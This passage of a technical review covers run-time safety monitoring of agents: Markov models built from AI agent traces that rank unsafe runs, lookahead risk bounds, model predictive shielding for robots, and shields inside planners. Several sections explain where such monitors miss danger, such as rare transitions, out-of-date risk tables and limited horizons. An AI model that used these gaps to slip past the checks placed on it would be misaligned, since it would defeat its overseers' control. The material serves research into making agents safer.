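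In the driving tests, the monitor warned before every violation in seven scenarios. It raised no false alarms on safe drives at a threshold of 0.3, but the false-alarm rate was 75 percent at 0.5 and 100 percent at 0.7. These figures can't show whether the probabilities were accurate, because the researchers selected safe and unsafe drives separately.

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's latest activity is enough to predict its next step. They built models with 7 to 43 states from twelve public collections of traces. Each state records only the latest activity, such as searching or editing a file. Across five collections, the average prediction error was 0.93 bits per step with the current state alone, and 0.73 bits when the predictor also used the last seven activities. For SWE-agent, which repairs software, the error fell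 from 1.07 to 0.69 bits. A Markov chain over these states therefore leaves out history that helps predict the next step.

The models may still be useful for safety despite this. Adding the previous activity to the state made the prediction of failed runs slightly worse. On a collection with safety labels, the models' features ranked an unsafe run above a safe one 89 percent of the time. A good ranking is enough to decide which runs a person should inspect first, but a threshold on risk also needs accurate probabilities, and ranking scores don't measure how accurate the probabilities are.

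Cho and colleagues also estimate how many traces a model needs to contain every transition. If there are r transitions and each appears in a trace with probability at least p, then

ln(r/β) / p

traces are enough to see all of them with probability 1 − β. For SWE-agent, with r = 51, p = 0.01 and β = 0.05, this gives 693. Seeing a transition once is far from knowing its probability, and the formula doesn't cover transitions that occur in fewer than 1 percent of traces. The method even deletes most transitions that appear only once in the data. That is reasonable for describing typical behaviour, but a safety model built this way could lose the rare step that leads to harm.

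Operators often replace the language model behind an agent, which may suddenly change the agent's behaviour. In three sets of customer-service tasks, Cho and colleagues found that one set of states and transitions fitted agents based on four different language models. The transitions seem to depend mostly on the tools and tasks. Predictions of failure transferred less well, with an average ranking score of 0.88 on the language model that supplied the training data and 0.79 on the others. After a replacement, an operator may be able to keep the list of transitions but should re-estimate the probabilities.

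## Combining stored values with a short lookahead

A k-step lookahead check treats every state at the end of its horizon as safe, but it can use stored values there instead. Before deployment, the designer computes a rough upper bound U on the minimal risk, and the check looks up U for the states it reaches after k steps. The stored values account for risk beyond the first k steps, and the lookahead tightens the bound for the current decision.

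### Why the result is still an upper bound

Let U_0 = U. In bad states U_k = 1, and in every other state

U_k(s) = min over a of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · U_{k−1}(s′)

This is the recursion for V_k with different starting values. To judge a single action, the check averages U_{k−1}(s′) over the action's outcomes.

The stored values must meet the condition that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues set for their risk-budget shield: applying the recursion once must not raise U in any state. Then for every k

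V(s) ≤ U_k(s) ≤ U(s)

so looking ahead never loosens the bound and never takes it below the true risk.

Averages and minima preserve order, so if one set of values is nowhere higher than another, the same is true after applying the recursion to both. The condition gives U_1 ≤ U_0. Applying the recursion repeatedly to both sides gives U_2 ≤ U_1 and so on, so U_k ≤ U. The proof that V ≤ U_k starts from V_0 ≤ U_0, which holds because V_0 is 0 outside the bad states. Applying the recursion n times gives V_n ≤ U_n ≤ U. As n grows, V_n approaches V, so V ≤ U. The recursion leaves V unchanged, so applying it k times to both sides of V ≤ U gives V ≤ U_k.

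In the three-state chain, suppose the designer has stored U = (0.3, 0.3, 0.1). The true minimal risks are (0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

| Steps k | Ending with 0: V_k in states 1, 2, 3 | Ending with stored values: U_k in states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

The start state has a stored value of 0.3, so it fails the risk limit of 0.2. One step of lookahead doesn't help, because the careful action leads to state 2, whose stored value is also 0.3. Two steps of lookahead reach state 3 and certify a risk of 0.1. An ordinary two-step check returns 0 for the start state, which is too low.

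The same lookahead tree can provide both U_k and V_k. The state is safe enough if U_k is within the limit, and too risky if V_k is above it. If the limit lies between the two values, the shield can look further ahead or treat the state as too risky.

How much the lookahead helps depends on the states in which it ends. Let e be the largest error of U, and let r be the probability that, after k steps, a run of the safest policy is in a state where U is inexact. The error of U_k(s) is then at most r · e. For state 1 of the chain, e is 0.2 and r falls from 1 to 0 at the second step. If most runs are still undecided after k steps and U is equally inaccurate everywhere, a short lookahead helps little.

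### Where the stored values can come from

Interval iteration produces suitable values even if the designer stops it early, because its upper bounds never increase from one round to the next. A model that merges states and assumes the worst case within each group also produces suitable values. The safest action for the group is at least as safe in each member state as it is for the group, so the condition also holds in the full model.

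The stored values can also be the risks of a fixed backup policy whose actions depend only on the current state. The lookahead recursion can always choose the backup policy's action, so the risk it computes is never higher than the backup policy's. This method requires evaluating only one policy, but the bound will be loose if that policy is much riskier than necessary.

Rounding the stored values up can break the condition. Suppose a state with a bound of 0.1 leads with equal probability to states with bounds of 0.101 and 0.099. Rounding up to two decimals gives 0.10 for the first state and 0.11 and 0.10 for the next two, whose average of 0.105 exceeds the first state's 0.10. The designer can fix this by raising each failing value to the next step on the scale and checking again until none fails. This process must end because no value has to exceed 1.

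### Dead ends and risk budgets

Combining stored upper bounds on risk with a short lookahead stops the robot from entering the tunnel with the hidden shaft. The true risk at the tunnel entrance is 1, so any valid upper bound U is also 1 there, and one step of lookahead from the junction is enough to block the tunnel. An ordinary lookahead check needed a horizon of 12. An imprecise U can only make the shield block too much, for example if U is also high on the open road.

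A lookahead check with stored values can also support a risk budget. The shield uses U_k(s′) as the minimum budget for each next state s′, so it must look k + 1 steps ahead from the current state. At least one action is always permitted because U_{k+1} ≤ U_k. In the chain with a limit of 0.2, the run could not begin using the stored values alone. With two steps of lookahead at each next state, the agent may take the risky action in state 1 and keep a budget of 0.111 for state 2, as it could with exact values.

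This argument assumes that every check looks equally far ahead. If a later check has less time, its bound may exceed the remaining budget. The shield can then follow the safest actions from the last completed check, because that check's results are still upper bounds.

### When the stored values are out of date

Suppose the danger in state 3 of the chain rises from 0.1 to 0.25. A two-step lookahead from state 1 ends at state 3 and uses the table's value there, which is still 0.1, even if the check has received the new probability. The shield therefore certifies a risk of 0.1, which is within the limit of 0.2, although the true minimal risk is now 0.25.

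A shield can detect this by applying the recursion once more at the end states, using the current probabilities. In state 3 the result is 0.25, which is higher than the stored 0.1, so the table no longer meets the condition. Even if the shield finds no such state near the agent, the table may be invalid elsewhere.

The designer can allow for changes in the model by computing U for a set of models, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do in their robust shield. The lookahead may then use newer, narrower ranges, and the condition still holds because considering fewer models can only lower the worst case. If a re-estimated model, like those in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, falls outside the original set, the designer can check whether U is still valid with one pass through the table.

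### Checking that a backup policy can still recover

Model predictive shielding stores a set of states instead of risk values. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) developed it for robots that move according to known, deterministic equations. The designer proves that a simple controller can keep the robot safe forever within an "invariant set", such as the states in which a walking robot stands upright. The backup policy combines this controller with a recovery policy, which tries to bring the robot into the set from elsewhere.

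At each step, the shield simulates the learned policy's next action, followed by up to N steps of the backup policy. If the simulated robot reaches the invariant set without passing through an unsafe state, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over until the learned policy passes the check again. This corresponds to a stored bound U that is 0 in the invariant set and 1 everywhere else, with a lookahead that follows only the backup policy.

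The run is safe if it starts in the invariant set. Every allowed action leads to a state from which the backup policy can recover, and following the backup policy from there leads only to other recoverable states. The backup policy does not need to be proven safe, because the shield tests it at every step. It can even be a neural network, and a poor one reduces performance but not safety. If the simulation does not finish in time, the shield can safely forbid the action.

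Following one policy takes time proportional to N, whereas exploring every choice can take exponentially longer. However, Könighofer and colleagues point out that the shield replaces a rejected action with one particular alternative, while other shields let the agent choose any safe action. The shield also rejects actions after which a better backup policy could have recovered.

Bastani tested the method on a cart that has to move while balancing a pole. The learned policy had trained on runs of 200 steps. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe without the shield, while all of them were safe with it. A version without the recovery policy was equally safe but barely moved, because it could not leave the invariant set. The proof for the invariant set used a polynomial approximation of the cart's equations, so the guarantee was not strict in this experiment.

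*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extended the method to random disturbances. The backup controller plans a route to a resting point and corrects its course along the way. The shield runs many simulations of this process and draws a box around the simulated states at each time step. It allows the action if every box lies in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set.

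Their formula for the number of samples is very cautious. With four state variables and the 1,500 samples used in their experiments, it gives only 95 percent confidence that no more than 15 percent of future states fall outside each box. A counting argument gives a tighter bound on the average probability. A new state lies outside the smallest box containing the samples only if it has the highest or lowest value of all 1,501 states for at least one of the four variables, which has a probability of at most 8/1,501, or about 0.5 percent. Over 20 time steps, the probability of falling outside a box at least once is at most 11 percent.

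Neither figure applies to the experiments, because Li and Bastani computed the boxes beforehand from one fixed starting state to save time. They also estimated the invariant set from samples. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee and that the full method is too slow for production systems.

According to the theorem, the robot will very probably remain in states from which it can recover, but the proof averages over the next disturbance. Suppose the shield accepts a failure probability of 0.05, and there is a 0.04 probability of a gust that makes a crash unavoidable. The shield allows the action, but if the gust occurs, the robot can no longer recover.

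Li and Bastani note that their result does not guarantee safety over an unlimited run. For a limited number of decisions, the earlier bound for absolute thresholds with a fallback applies if the backup policy depends only on the current state. The backup policy's risk at the start replaces the minimal risk, and its highest risk after an allowed action replaces λ. If these risks are 0 and 0.01, the bound for 100 decisions is again 63 percent. The measured results were much better. In each of three environments, the shielded robot stayed safe in all 150 runs, which rules out a risk above about 2 percent with 95 percent confidence. In the hardest environment, the probability of reaching the goal fell by about 20 percent.

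The guarantee fails if the invariant set is no longer safe. For example, if the design treats any stopped car as safe, the car may stop on a railway crossing. The run-time simulation cannot detect this danger because it ends when the car reaches the invariant set. New fixed obstacles are less of a problem if the car's sensors detect them in time, since the simulation can include them.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) bases its guarantee on the same property, that the backup policy never leaves the states from which it can recover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) applies the idea to dynamics learned from data. The learned model gives a range for each prediction, and the shield checks whether the whole range returns to the invariant set.

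### Adapting a shield to new requirements

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, so its safety requirements change during the run. A designer could compute a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles, or the robot could compute a new shield whenever it sees something new. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) instead compute one shield for each possible obstacle before deployment. At run time, the robot combines the shields for the obstacles that are present.

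These are classical shields, so they permit every action after which the robot can certainly stay safe. The first step keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields permit, but this is not enough to guarantee safety. In the earlier example of an aisle that ends in a T-junction, suppose one obstacle blocks the left branch and another blocks the right. Each shield accounts for only one obstacle, so it lets the robot enter the aisle because the other branch appears free. At the junction, the two shields have no permitted action in common.

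The second step therefore removes every state without a permitted action, then every action that could lead to a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the example, it removes the junction and then the action of entering the aisle. Corsi and colleagues prove that the result permits as much as a shield computed from scratch. Any controller that avoids both obstacles also avoids each one, so the separate shields permit all of its actions. The second step only removes actions that no such controller could use.

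In the experiments, the coarsest grid divided the square area the robot could see into 400 cells. Preparing for every combination of blocked cells would have required 2^400 shields instead of 400. Preparation took 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the grid. Adapting the shield took from a fraction of a second to several seconds per step on average, and was up to five times faster than computing a new one. This is still slow for a model in which each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would have to wait in a safe place or act less often.

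The shield must also leave the robot in a position from which the next shield can keep it safe. Corsi and colleagues treat everything outside the visible area as an obstacle. When the robot moves and sees more, some of these assumed obstacles disappear, so the previous plan for staying safe still works. The robot had no collisions in the tests but sometimes got stuck.

The guarantee covers only the obstacles and disturbances included in the design. If the floor is more slippery than the model allows, or an obstacle starts to move, both the separate shields and their combination are wrong. Corsi and colleagues leave moving obstacles and probabilistic requirements for future work.

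Combining permitted actions would not work with a risk threshold, because small risks from several hazards add up. Stored upper bounds can avoid this problem. As in the safe method for several adversaries, the designer fixes one route and stores the risk from each possible hazard along it. The shield then adds the risks of the hazards that are present. If the hazards don't affect each other's behaviour, this sum, capped at 1, meets the condition for U, so a lookahead can improve it.

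### Shields inside a planner's search tree

Some agents plan during the run, for example with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures, builds them into a tree, and spends more simulations on actions that have earned high rewards so far. A shield can prune the actions it blocks from this tree. For safety, it only has to prune at the root, where the agent chooses its next real action. Pruning deeper in the tree improves the reward estimates, because otherwise the planner may choose an action for the sake of a later one that the shield will block.

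*Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin, 2020) proves that, given enough simulations, a pruned search still finds the best action within its horizon if the pruning keeps at least one best plan and removes only whole actions, leaving at least one in every state the search can reach. If the pruning removed only the harmful outcome of the risky action in the three-state chain, that action would look safe. A precomputed shield can do the pruning, but the theorem concerns reward, so the safety guarantee still has to come from the shield.

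*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) uses stored shields for robots that are unsure of their position. Before deployment, the method computes a list of the sets of possible positions from which the robot can avoid all unsafe states and reach its goal with certainty. At run time, the planner represents the robot's position by a sample of possible states and prunes any action that leads to a set not on the list. The shields kept the robots safe and barely slowed the planning. Pruning throughout the search tree generally earned more reward than pruning only at the root.

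A planner that simulates moves from sampled states can miss a danger. In one example, a robot that moves east normally advances one cell, but slides a second cell into an obstacle with probability 0.2. If the planner simulates this move once for each of ten sampled states in that position, it misses the collision with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent. With 30 samples, the probability is 0.1 percent. A planner that knows the possible transitions can list them all and avoid this error.

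*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) recomputes the safe sets at each step from predictions of how other agents will move. This keeps the sets up to date, but the shield does not apply beyond the prediction horizon, so distant dead ends are again a problem.

*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) measured how much time a shield adds to a planner for PAC-MAN. Without a shield, the planner took 9 seconds per decision and won 55 percent of games. With the shield, the model checker Storm calculated the probability of surviving the next eight steps at the root of the search tree and kept only the safest actions. This added 8 seconds per decision, which made it too slow to use at every node.

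Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate Storm's results, which reduced the time per call from 8 seconds to 3 milliseconds. When used only at the root, the network kept the player alive in 71 percent of games, compared with 90 percent for Storm. But the network was fast enough to use at every node, where it raised the win rate to 87 percent. Training it took 9,000 hours of processor time, about as much as it saves over 4 million calls.

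A precomputed table of risks might have been better than either. The safety-relevant model has about 10 million states, and Chakraborty and colleagues note that model checkers can handle up to 100 million states. With four actions per state and four bytes per risk, the table would take up 160 megabytes and give exact eight-step values at every node.

If the ghosts change their behaviour, both the network and the table go out of date. A planner whose simulator receives the new behaviour can help detect this, because its simulations show how often permitted actions lead to harm. A single simulated collision disproves a stored risk of 0. Checking a higher stored risk requires simulations that take the safest action at every later step, because an ordinary search also tries dangerous actions.
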